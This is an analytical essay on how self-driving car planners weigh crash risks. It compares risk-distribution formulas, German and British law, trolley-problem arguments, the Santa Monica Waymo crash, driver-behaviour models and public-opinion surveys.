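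Harm depends mostly on how abruptly a crash changes a person's velocity. For road user A in a collision with B, the planner calculates:

change in A's velocity = mass of B / (mass of A + mass of B) × √(*v*ᴬ² + *v*ᴮ² − 2*v*ᴬ*v*ᴮ cos α)

The square root gives the speed of one relative to the other, where *v*ᴬ and *v*ᴮ are their speeds and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary child of 30 kilograms, the child's velocity changes by 9.8 metres per second and the car's by only 0.2. A second formula converts the change in velocity into harm:

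harm = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁ × change in velocity − *c*ₐ))

The constant *c*ₐ depends on where the impact occurs. Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to fit the constants separately for vehicle occupants and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The result is the probability of an injury that doctors would class as serious or worse.

This formula contains several value judgements, most of them deliberate. It leaves out property damage, age, sex and quality of life. It also doesn't rank death above a lifelong disability, because Geisslinger and colleagues didn't think software should decide which is worse. They made the figures for the left and right sides of a vehicle symmetrical, because the crash records would otherwise have biased the model against front-seat passengers.

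### A limit on risk, then a score

Before scoring the possible paths, the planner rules out any that exceed a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however much time it loses. If every path exceeds the limit, the car still has to take one, so the planner ignores comfort and travel time and scores the paths on risk alone.

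Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose a value for the limit. They suggest today's level of safety with human drivers as a first indication, but expect the public to demand considerably more safety from self-driving cars.

When a path within the limit is available, its total cost is the sum of its costs for risk, comfort and mobility. The risk cost combines four principles:

risk cost = *w*₁ × overall risk + *w*₂ × inequality + *w*₃ × worst harm − *w*₁ × responsibility

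Geisslinger and colleagues use the term "Bayes principle" for the utilitarian rule of minimising overall risk, which is the sum of everyone's risks divided by the number of road users.

The equality principle concerns how risk is distributed among road users, which such a total leaves out. The planner calculates the average difference in risk across all pairs of road users.

The maximin principle, which Geisslinger and colleagues trace to Rawls, concerns the worst that could happen to anyone. Its cost function takes the greatest possible harm to any road user, regardless of probability, and raises it to a power γ of at least 1. Because harm lies between 0 and 1, a higher γ makes the result smaller, which partly compensates for ignoring how unlikely most crashes are.

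The responsibility principle gives less weight to a risk when the person facing it helped create it. Each road user has a number *r*, at least 0 and less than 1, and the planner multiplies each person's risk by *r* and adds up the results. To find *r*, it calculates the area each person could reach without breaking traffic rules. A person who would be hit outside that area bears some responsibility, and so does a driver who runs into the vehicle ahead. Motor vehicles always have a small *r* because their mass and speed create most of the danger on the road. Geisslinger and colleagues also want to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of self-driving cars just because they know the cars will stop.

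The shared weight *w*₁ is meant to guarantee that the car never seeks to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit. The published formula doesn't quite achieve this, because it divides the sum for overall risk by the number of road users but not the sum for responsibility. With three road users, the risk to anyone with an *r* above one third would count negatively, so the car would get a better score for endangering them more. Dividing both sums by the number of road users solves the problem.

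### The child in the road under each principle

The table applies the first three principles to the scene, with γ set to 1.

| Cost term | Brake in lane | Brake and swerve | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | 0.31 / 3 = 0.103 | 0.29 / 3 = 0.097 | Swerving |
| Inequality | 0.60 / 3 = 0.200 | 0.14 / 3 = 0.047 | Swerving |
| Worst harm | 0.6 | 0.8 | Braking |
| Total with equal weights | 0.903 | 0.943 | Braking |

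Two of the three principles favour swerving, yet with equal weights the car brakes in its lane. This is because the worst-harm term is the only one that leaves out probability, which makes it larger than the others. The principles don't determine the weights or the value of γ, but both affect the decision. The car would swerve if an engineer lowered the worst-harm weight below 0.8 and kept the other two at 1, or kept the weights equal and raised γ to 8.

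The maximin result is also surprising because the contractarian rule in de Moura and colleagues' planner draws on Rawls too, yet it favours swerving. That rule is based on the highest expected harm to any one person, which falls on the child if the car brakes. Geisslinger and colleagues' maximin rule favours braking because it is based on the highest possible harm, which the two adults face if the car swerves, even though that crash has only a 15% probability.

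According to the summary in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* by Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) argued in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. The scene with the child is one such scenario. This conflict doesn't by itself discredit the planner, since people's moral principles conflict too, but it means that the planner's decisions depend heavily on how the principles are weighted.

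Responsibility could change the result further. Suppose the child ran out where pedestrians had no right to cross. If we ignore the small *r* for motor vehicles, overall risk under the corrected formula favours braking once the child's *r* exceeds 0.08. Even a slight reduction for responsibility would therefore leave only one of the two principles in favour of swerving.

Most people would say that a seven-year-old bears little or no blame for running into the road, but a planner that ignores age can't make that allowance. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. In their example, the software can't distinguish a pedestrian who runs into the street out of carelessness from one who is fleeing for his life.

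The maximum acceptable risk could make these weights irrelevant. If the limit for any one person were 0.2, braking would exceed it because the child's risk is 0.30, and the car would have to swerve. If the limit were 0.1, both options would exceed it, and the choice would depend on the weights again. A realistic limit would probably be far lower than either, so the weights would matter most in the emergencies that people worry about.

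### What happened in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with two others in 2,000 simulated scenarios on city streets, country roads and motorways from the United States, Europe and China. Some scenarios came from recordings of real traffic, and researchers had constructed others to be dangerous. The "selfish" planner minimised only the risk to its own car, and the "standard" one ignored risk. The ethical planner gave equal weight to all its principles except responsibility, which it left out because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

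Most risks were close to zero with all three planners, so the comparison used the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one, but exposed other people to much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Their risk fell by more than the car's rose, though they still faced the highest risks because a crash hurts them most.

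The harm formula helps to explain this. A selfish planner counts only harm to the car's own passengers. It already gives weight to a crash with a lorry, which would injure them, but almost none to hitting a child, because that barely changes the car's velocity.

The simulated crashes gave weaker support. They broadly followed the same pattern, but pedestrians and cyclists came to about as much harm with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. That is plausible, but it means the evidence for the main benefit comes from the planner's own risk estimates. The two planners used for comparison were also easy to beat. A better comparison would be a planner that gives everyone's risk the same weight but has no equality or maximin term, which would show whether those principles add anything.

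### Whose estimate of the risk?

Tolksdorf and colleagues question an assumption built into the ethical planner, that the car's own estimate of a risk is the right one to minimise. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and then cuts in. The car has tracked the other vehicle throughout and calculates a low risk, but the other driver hasn't seen it coming and has good reason to be alarmed.

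Their planner therefore makes two estimates for each nearby road user. One is the risk that a collision poses to the car, given what the car knows about the other road user. The other is the risk to that road user, given how well they can probably predict what the car will do. The planner can then minimise one of three costs:

egoistic cost = average risk to the car from each other road user

altruistic cost = average risk to each other road user from the car

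collective cost = (egoistic cost + altruistic cost) / 2

If everyone in the scene with the child had the same information, an egoistic planner would brake, because braking exposes its passenger to a risk of 0.01 instead of 0.12. An altruistic planner would swerve, because swerving lowers the combined risk to the child and the oncoming driver from 0.30 to 0.17. A collective planner would also swerve, but only by a small margin, as under the Bayes principle.

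Tolksdorf and colleagues tested the three planners on 683 scenarios: 547 at a T-junction, 71 where lanes merge and 65 recorded on an American highway. They ran each one seven times, varying how uncertain the other road users were about the car. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered each other road user's risk by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the highest combined risk. It put its car in considerable danger and protected others little better than the collective planner.

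Considering others slowed the collective planner very little. At the T-junction, it covered about 52 metres on average, almost the same as the egoistic planner, while the altruistic planner covered as little as 46. The collective planner also drove more assertively when other drivers could predict its movements well. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when they were fairly certain what it would do, and otherwise slowed down and waited for a wider one.

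The figures need some caution because a planner that minimises collective risk would be expected to do well on a measure of collective risk. The other vehicles also followed fixed paths, so a surprised driver could not brake sharply or swerve, and surprise could not cause a crash. The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish between putting other people in danger and making them feel unsafe. Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models of how people predict a self-driving car's behaviour are at an early stage.

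They criticise the earlier planner for ignoring all differences between road users' perspectives. This is fair about differences in what people know, but not entirely fair about differences in how badly a crash would hurt them, because Geisslinger and colleagues' harm formula gives the lighter party a larger change in velocity and treats pedestrians differently from people in cars.

### The German rules

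Germany has gone further than most countries in writing such principles into law. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by its transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The commission held that authorities should license these systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, and that manufacturers should design cars to avoid critical situations. It also held that where harm is unavoidable, protecting people comes before protecting animals or property.

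The commission thought that no general rule could settle a true dilemma between one human life and another beyond ethical doubt, because too much depends on the situation. But it said that software must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex or physical or mental condition, or offset one victim against another. Programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may still be justifiable. People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not.

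The permission to reduce injuries in general is in tension with the ban on offsetting victims. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish a policy that lowers everyone's risk in advance from a decision to kill an identified person to save others. A planner that adds up risks seems acceptable as a policy of this kind, but in the last second before a crash, when the people at risk are plainly visible, its choice looks more like a decision to kill one person to save others.

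Parliament made part of this binding in 2021. The Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz and last amended in May 2026) requires every driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider their importance and put human life first. If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weight those lives by personal characteristics.

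A regulation on approving such vehicles, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), also from the Bundesministerium der Justiz, requires the car to detect road users, bystanders, animals and objects, and to predict how they will move, assuming that vehicles can brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. The car must then weigh the risks to all the interests affected and carry out a suitable manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving. So German law already requires the kind of weighing that Geisslinger and colleagues propose, though not their formula.

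In the scene with the child, the Act rules out the solution based on the value-of-life model, which gave a boy a higher value than a man. The car must not protect the child more because of age, even though many people would want it to. Traffic conduct isn't obviously a personal characteristic, so a reduction for responsibility may be lawful. The Act otherwise leaves the choice open. Swerving slightly reduces the total risk and braking avoids the more severe possible crash, so either could count as reducing harm. The provision also doesn't mention how many people are in danger, so it doesn't repeat the commission's ban on offsetting victims.

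The Act is stricter about ordinary traffic rules than Gerdes and Thornton, whose car may cross a line to pass an obstacle. Under German law, a driverless car that cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule must stop in as safe a place as possible and switch on its hazard lights. It can suggest a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. A person therefore makes the moral judgement about breaking a rule, at least when there is time to ask one.

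These rules have had little testing in daily traffic. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, explains that driverless cars may operate only in areas that the authorities have approved. *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (Kizilirmak, 2026) reports that most German services are still trials or pilots. Waymo announced in September 2026 that it would begin test drives in Munich and hoped to open a commercial service there towards the end of 2027.

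### Do the weights bring human judgement back in?

A critic can say that this approach only moves human moral judgement into the choice of weights. Somebody has to choose the weight on the worst harm, and the car brakes or swerves depending on whether that weight is above or below 0.8. Paulo and Kirchmair insist in a later book on regulating self-driving cars, quoted by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, that "we the people have to decide" whom the cars save. Geisslinger and colleagues do not deny this. They want the weights to come from a social consensus among all road users and propose studies of which settings users prefer.

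Defenders can reply that they still want to use human judgement, but not as a pattern to copy. Legislators who set a speed limit make a moral judgement without imitating how anyone drives. They set the limit in advance, for everybody, and have to give reasons that others can challenge. Choosing general weights also makes it harder to favour oneself, because most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians. In the Danish experiment by Frank and colleagues, by contrast, people judged a single crash very differently depending on whose place they imagined themselves in.

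Argument alone can also rule out some weights, because no survey is needed to establish that a car should not endanger people for no one's benefit. With the equal weights that Geisslinger and colleagues used in their simulations, the planner would choose a slightly different way of braking in lane even if it raised the oncoming driver's risk from 0 to 0.01 and helped nobody. Overall risk would rise by 0.003, but inequality would fall by 0.007 because the driver's risk would be closer to the child's. De Moura and colleagues met the same levelling-down problem with their egalitarian rule. To prevent it, *w*₁ must be at least twice *w*₂, whatever the number of road users.

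This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle what the car should do. With *w*₁ at 2 and *w*₂ at 1, the car in the scene swerves if *w*₃ is below about 0.83 and brakes if it is higher. Reasonable people could defend either setting. If engineers choose between them by asking users what they prefer, they are again collecting human judgements, though about general settings rather than individual crashes.

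Geisslinger and colleagues weaken their case when they describe user choice as an important requirement and suggest that even individuals may want different weights. If owners could set the weights, those who wanted maximum protection for themselves could make a fair planner favour them over other road users, which public principles were supposed to prevent. Poszler notes that documents from the European Commission, Canada and Britain all call for equal consideration of passengers and other road users. Owners could adjust the weights only within narrow limits if the planner were to meet that standard.

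A parliament could set the weights, as it sets speed limits. The German provisions on collision avoidance don't specify any, so for now the manufacturer chooses them. The Federal Motor Transport Authority checks whether the car meets the legal requirements, can demand access to its software and algorithms, and must withdraw approval if the car no longer complies. The Act also requires the car's keeper to store data on accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves, so the authority can later examine how the weights affected the car's behaviour.

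## Is the car's situation like the human driver's?

A manufacturer chooses a planner's weights months before anybody steps into the road, while a human driver makes no such choice in advance. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) count this difference as one of three reasons not to treat programming a car for crashes as a trolley problem.

Their own example does look like one at first. A heavy truck leaves its lane and heads straight for a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can save them only by swerving onto the pavement, where it will probably kill an elderly pedestrian.

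In a trolley case, one person has to decide on the spot. For the car, the morally important decision comes earlier, when people plan how it should respond, and in traffic the car only carries out that plan. Several parties can take part in the planning, and they can consider many features of many situations, whereas a trolley case includes only a few. Nyholm and Smids point out that the driver of an ordinary car resembles the bystander at the switch much more than a programmer does.

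The second difference is responsibility. People discussing a trolley case set aside moral and legal responsibility, but a company that programs a car can't. The third is uncertainty. The bystander knows exactly who will die on each track, while the planner has only probabilities. Nyholm and Smids think that reasoning about risk is different in kind from reasoning about known facts.

If they are right about the timing, some experiments studied the wrong kind of decision. The virtual-reality study by Sütfeld and colleagues gave participants at the wheel as little as one second to decide, but a company setting weights needs to know what policy people would choose beforehand for every car on the road. End-to-end systems complicate this a little, because the engineers who train one also decide in advance, but they don't know what the car would do in a case like this.

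### Rare dilemmas and ordinary streets

Johannes Himmelreich's *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) argues that the assumptions behind a collision dilemma conflict with each other. According to the summary in Keeling's *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019), a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face a dilemma, while one moving fast enough to face a dilemma is unlikely to have enough control to choose who gets hurt.

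Himmelreich prefers to look at mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing when a pedestrian might step out. These require specific answers, because an engineer has to decide how hard the car should brake, and the answers apply on a huge scale, because every car with the same software repeats them. Noah Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) takes a similar view. Goodall worries that the trolley problem could become the only ethical problem the public associates with these cars, and proposes risk management instead. The planners that distribute risk among road users take this approach.

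The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) notes that trolley cases let us ignore whether the trolley could stop in time or avoid the collision in some other way. A self-driving car's motion planner spends nearly all its time on those questions.

Himmelreich's argument about control is persuasive for the most clear-cut dilemmas, but control comes in degrees. In the scene with the child, the car can't guarantee any outcome, but its choice of path can reduce the child's risk from 0.30 to 0.05. Human drivers also occasionally face something close to a real dilemma. Science Focus' *Could your self-driving car choose to kill you?* describes a South African crash in which a bus driver had to choose between two bad options. Three passengers died, and the police talked of prosecuting the driver for culpable homicide.

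### What simplified cases can isolate

Keeling accepts, for the sake of argument, that no self-driving car will ever face a trolley case, but still thinks such cases matter. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law describes many real gases well. Similarly, a trolley case removes the complications of real traffic so that we can see how one property of an act affects whether it is permissible.

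Keeling uses this method to test the view that avoiding harm is all that matters. In his example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the self-driving car brakes, the motorcyclist will slide into the pedestrians and kill them. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but deflect the skid and save the crowd. On this view, the car must accelerate. Keeling thinks braking is surely permissible, so it must also matter whether the car does harm or merely allows it.

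This is useful to an engineer because if total risk were the only ethical term in the cost function, the car would steer into the motorcyclist, and the engineer could not learn from crash statistics alone that that choice was a mistake.

The distinction between doing and allowing harm helps less with the child in the road. Foot thought a trolley driver may steer towards one worker instead of five because the driver kills somebody either way, and so faces a conflict between two duties not to kill. The self-driving car is in a similar position because its own movement would cause any injury on either path. The distinction therefore doesn't favour either path, and the planner still has to compare the risks.

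Keeling also answers Nyholm and Smids on uncertainty. A planner that weights outcomes by their probability first needs a value for each outcome, and trolley cases help to determine those values. Estimating the probabilities is a further problem, but there is no point in calculating expected value before settling what is valuable. He gives a similar reply about responsibility, which trolley cases leave out. They can't provide the whole answer, but the properties they isolate are still relevant.

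This argument should not be dismissed, but its comparison with gases has a weakness. Nobody can check a moral principle the way physicists can measure real gases to find out where the law fails, and the intuitions behind the principle may not be stable. In the experiments by Frank and colleagues, for instance, whether the car would do harm or merely allow it hardly affected people's choices.

Some morally relevant properties also exist only under uncertainty. Braking in lane, for example, concentrates risk on the child, which may be unfair even if nobody ends up hurt. A case with certain outcomes can't isolate that question of fairness. So Keeling's defence works for harms and duties, but not for the fair distribution of risk, which is the most important question for the planner in this scene.

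### Twohig's claim and a crash in Santa Monica

Some people in the industry go further than Himmelreich. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports that David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, believes self-driving cars will never choose who lives and who dies. He calls the trolley problem a myth because, in theory, a self-driving car could not end up in a situation where it can't prevent the accident. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem'* (2016) had already reported engineers' view that a car facing such a dilemma has gone wrong earlier.

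Twohig claims that the car can always avoid the crash and that it will never select a victim. A crash involving a Waymo car had disproved the first claim seven months earlier.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a collision near a school in Santa Monica on the morning of 23 January 2026. A 9-year-old got out of a queuing car and ran into the road in front of that car and behind a large SUV. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph in a school zone where the limit was 25 mph. It braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her.

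Better software can't remove this limit altogether. If a car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, a plausible figure for a dry road, it needs about 3.6 metres to stop from 17 mph even if it reacts instantly. To be sure of stopping within one metre, it would have to pass every parked car at no more than about 9 mph.

The second claim fits this case better. The car was empty, and neither account describes a choice between people. But one crash can't support "never", and a planner can affect who gets hurt without singling out a victim, simply by choosing between paths that put different people at risk.

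The crash is better evidence for Himmelreich's and Goodall's emphasis on ordinary driving. Equally hard braking over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. By Waymo's figures, that amount was at least 17² − 6² = 253. Since 15² is only 225, a car doing 15 mph that braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped before it reached her. The speeds are rounded, so this is only a rough calculation. The speed limit had been 15 mph until about 40 feet before the crash site. The 2 mph difference, set before anyone could see the child, may have mattered more than anything the car did afterwards.

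The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, considers this earlier stage in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened its own investigation. The agency asks whether the car showed appropriate caution given the nearby school, the time of day and the presence of young pedestrians.

### How people respond in an emergency

Models such as Rest's and Haidt's describe how people reach moral judgements, but a driver in an emergency may not be making one.

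*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what drivers do. Three of its seven authors work at Delft University of Technology and four at Waymo. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that living things act to keep their surprise low over time. Observations are unsurprising, in this sense, when they are what a creature of that kind expects and prefers. A driver, for example, expects to make progress, stay in lane and not crash.

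The simulated driver in the model sees how large another vehicle appears and how fast that apparent size is growing, but not the vehicle's actual distance or speed. Psychologists call this growth looming. At twice the distance, the same closing speed produces about a quarter as much looming, and the simulated driver doesn't notice looming below a threshold. This is one reason people are slow to realise that a distant car ahead is braking.

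The model then generates many possible futures for the other vehicle. It gives more weight to those in which the vehicle follows traffic norms, such as keeping to its lane, because treating every physically possible future as equally likely would mean braking for every oncoming car. Once the other vehicle starts to break a norm, the model gives more weight to further violations.

At each moment, the model measures how badly the simulated driver's current plan is likely to turn out, given the driver's preferences, and adds this "surprise" to a running total. The driver makes a completely new plan only when the total reaches a threshold, so a predicted danger does not immediately change what it does. To make the new plan, it considers a limited number of combinations of braking and steering and picks the one with the best expected result. It prefers to avoid a collision, or at least reduce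 the impact speed, and also to keep its speed, stay in lane, avoid harsh movements and maintain a safe distance.

In one run, the simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive that the vehicle ahead had started to brake. Surprise took another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold, and moving the foot to the brake pedal took 0.2 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 19 metres in those 1.4 seconds.

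### Three simulated emergencies

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in three kinds of emergency. For a braking vehicle ahead, they used earlier analyses that combined results from many drivers. For an oncoming car that cuts across the driver's lane, they used a simulator study in Leeds, with 21 or 22 responses for each of three angles. For a car that turns right on a red light into the driver's path, they used a simulator study in Guelph, Canada, with 26 responses for each of two versions.

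| Emergency | Human drivers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | Responded sooner and braked harder when it was more urgent | Same pattern over 896 runs |
| Oncoming car cuts across steeply | Mostly escaped towards the opposite lane | Mostly did the same |
| Oncoming car cuts across at a medium angle | Mostly collided | Collided in 82.3% of runs |
| Oncoming car enters the lane only partly | Mostly escaped towards the shoulder | Mostly did the same, colliding in 6.3% |
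| Car turns right after waiting at the line | Mostly avoided it | Mostly avoided it |
| Car turns right without slowing | Often collided | Often collided, but slightly less |

The researchers adjusted the model's settings by hand to fit the first two emergencies, so the match there is less impressive than it looks. They left the settings alone for the right-turning car, and the model's median reaction times were still generally within 0.2 seconds of people's, which is good evidence that the model captures something general. But when the oncoming car entered the lane only partly, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

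Changing parts of the model showed why people crash. Without the gradual build-up of surprise, the simulated driver reacted at once and avoided every collision with the car that turned without slowing. It also avoided nearly all of these collisions when it didn't expect others to follow norms. When it could consider ten times as many plans, its collision rate at the medium angle fell from 82.3% to 51.6%.

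Some of these human limits help in other situations. A driver who expects every norm to fail can hardly drive in ordinary traffic, and one who swerves early may hit an oncoming car that corrects its course. But a self-driving car that copied the whole human process would also have many of the same crashes.

### Judging a case and driving a car

The simulated driver brakes, swerves and crashes much as people do, but it makes no moral judgement at any point in this process. It never recognises a moral issue, feels disapproval or weighs a duty against a consequence. Its traffic norms are predictions of what others will do, not duties it owes them.

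Rationalist and intuitionist models seem to describe a different activity from driving. The children in Kohlberg's studies and the participants in Haidt's judged stories about other people's conduct, and people who answer questions about collision dilemmas also judge a situation from outside, without having to control a moving car. An engineer who wants software to do "what a human would do" therefore has to choose between what people do at the wheel and what they approve of afterwards, and models of moral judgement cover only the second.

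Each emergency involved only one other vehicle, so participants never had to choose between endangering one person and another. The model also doesn't cover how a driver perceives someone crossing from the side, so it can't yet simulate a driver who meets the child in the road. A moral reaction may still affect how people steer when a child is on one side and a wall on the other, but it would have little time to do so, because 1.4 seconds passed before the first braking.

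Morality may well influence the driver earlier. A person who has thought about what a car can do to a child may drive more slowly past schools for years, much as Pizarro and Bloom argue that past reasoning shapes later intuitions. In the model, this would appear as a stronger preference for safe margins. The modellers set those preferences, and the source of the preferences is outside the model, just as the source of a planner's weights is outside the planner.

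### The human driver as a yardstick

Waymo uses this model to assess its cars but does not install it in them. An earlier version, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Waymo (2022) explains that NIEON's response time starts when the situation becomes surprising and depends on how quickly events develop, and that the benchmark is meant to outperform the typical human driver. Waymo (2026) has now adopted the active inference model under the name Reference Driver (ReD). NIEON focuses on when a person would react, while ReD also simulates which manoeuvre they would choose. ReD needs no human annotation, so engineers could run it on thousands of simulated conflicts.

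Waymo describes ReD as a benchmark of a "careful, competent" driver. That phrase sets a standard for how people should drive, but the published model reproduces how ordinary participants drove in a simulator. It leaves out distraction, which makes it better than the average driver, but it keeps people's limited ability to plan. A self-driving car that crashed in 60% of the medium-angle emergencies would still crash much less often than the model. That may be a fair comparison for an emergency in which most people would crash, but it doesn't show that a 60% crash rate is good enough.

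A model of reactions can also leave out what happened before the emergency. After the Santa Monica crash, Waymo said that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph, compared with under 6 mph for its car. This comparison helps assess the car's braking. But "the same situation" includes travelling at 17 mph past a queue of cars outside a school, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly. Waymo says that ReD can also represent drivers who anticipate a risk and avoid the conflict, and comparing the car with them would be better.

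Crash rates do reflect everyday caution. Waymo reports that its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, over more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026. *3,1 fois moins d'accidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the American insurers' road safety institute found 68% fewer crashes. However, the human drivers in such comparisons include people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so beating their average is a lower standard than matching a careful driver.

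Britain has chosen the higher standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The wording is close to the existing test for careless driving, which compares a motorist's conduct with what is expected of a competent and careful driver. A common habit such as speeding can still count as careless under that test, because courts don't apply it by measuring what most motorists do.

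The Act is not yet fully in force. In June 2025 the government announced that small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services could start in spring 2026, and that it would implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. Much will depend on the statement of safety principles, because the phrase "careful and competent" does not specify a reaction time or maximum risk that an engineer could design to.

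The standard also specifies how safe a car should be, but not whom it should protect when the risks conflict. Human drivers rarely have to answer for that choice. English courts make allowances for people who must act in the "agony of the moment", such as a driver who had a second to think and swerved the wrong way. A manufacturer can hardly ask for the same allowance, because it had months to decide how the car should weigh those risks.

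## Do people want cars to decide as people do?

Supporters of transferring human ethical models to self-driving cars often say that people will accept a car that judges as they do. This assumes that people apply the same norms to cars and drivers, and that they would ride in a car that follows those norms. Experiments have tested both assumptions.

### Approving of a car and buying it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, reports six online surveys of 1,928 US residents, run in 2015. Science in the Classroom reprints the paper with annotations as *Driving on autopilot*. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing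 the passenger to save one pedestrian.

People were less willing to buy such a car. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with somebody else, in some cases a family member. They still rated the sacrifice as moral on balance. But when they imagined dying with a family member, their median likelihood of buying the car was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as software for other people's cars, but only 33 as software they would buy themselves.

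Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by a choice that leaves everybody worse off if everybody makes it. Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose a person's own car adds 2 units of risk a year if it minimises casualties and 1 if it protects its passenger, while other people's cars add 1 unit if they minimise casualties and 4 if they protect their own passengers. The person's total risk is then:

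| | Other cars minimise casualties | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Own car minimises casualties | 3 | 6 |
| Own car protects its passenger | 2 | 5 |

The protective car lowers its owner's risk by one unit, whatever other people do. If everyone reasons this way, they all end up with a risk of 5, when they could have had 3.

Governments often solve such problems by regulation, as when schools require vaccination. Most respondents didn't want regulation here. In the sixth survey, with 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without a rule requiring it to minimise casualties and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore worried that such a rule could delay safer cars and so cause more deaths than it prevented.

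These answers are more than a decade old, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that public opinion might change. The surveys also asked people about buying a car just after they had imagined dying in it, which may have made them less willing to buy one. In a driverless taxi, the operator chooses the software instead of the passenger, though it still has a reason to favour the people who pay the fares.

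The incentive also exists outside collision dilemmas, because a car's position in its lane can favour the passenger on every trip. So even if people agree on how cars should behave, a company can't infer from that agreement what its customers will choose.

### The same crash with and without a driver

In their fifth survey, Bonnefon and colleagues asked 376 people about a human driver or an algorithm that could sacrifice the person in the car to save one or ten pedestrians. Participants considered the sacrifice about equally moral for the driver and the algorithm, with a median rating of 70 out of 100. They were more willing to have the law require it of an algorithm than of a person, but average support was below the midpoint for both.

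Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) made a fuller comparison in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*. In virtual reality, 184 people watched a car that had to endanger one of two groups. Half the scenes had a human driver. In the others, the car had no steering wheel and was labelled as self-driving. Participants watched from the viewpoint of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, saw both possible manoeuvres, and chose the one they found more acceptable.

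Their choices depended mostly on who was in danger. A statistical model fitted to the results gave a 71% chance that a participant would rather endanger a larger group of adults than a smaller group that included children. It gave an 84% chance that a participant would rather hit one person on the pavement than two on the road, or two on the pavement than four on the road. This conflicts with the German ethics commission's rule against sacrificing people who have no part in creating the risk. Nearly everyone preferred the car to hit a parked van rather than pedestrians. Opinion split almost evenly when the choice was between hitting pedestrians and driving off a cliff, and passengers were much less willing to choose the cliff than observers were.

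Whether a person or software was driving made no statistically significant difference in any of the three kinds of scene, but this doesn't show that people judge the two alike. If they did, differences as large as those observed would still turn up by chance in about 7% to 10% of such experiments, which is fairly close to the usual 5% threshold. Only about 92 people judged each type of driver, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

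A second experiment, with 368 people online, did find some differences. Participants watched short animations in which a car came over a hill and either hit one to four pedestrians or swerved. In some scenes, swerving meant hitting a passing train and endangering the person in the car. When the car was self-driving, participants in every position became significantly more willing to accept swerving into the train once there were two pedestrians instead of one. When a human was driving, observers became significantly more willing only when there were four.

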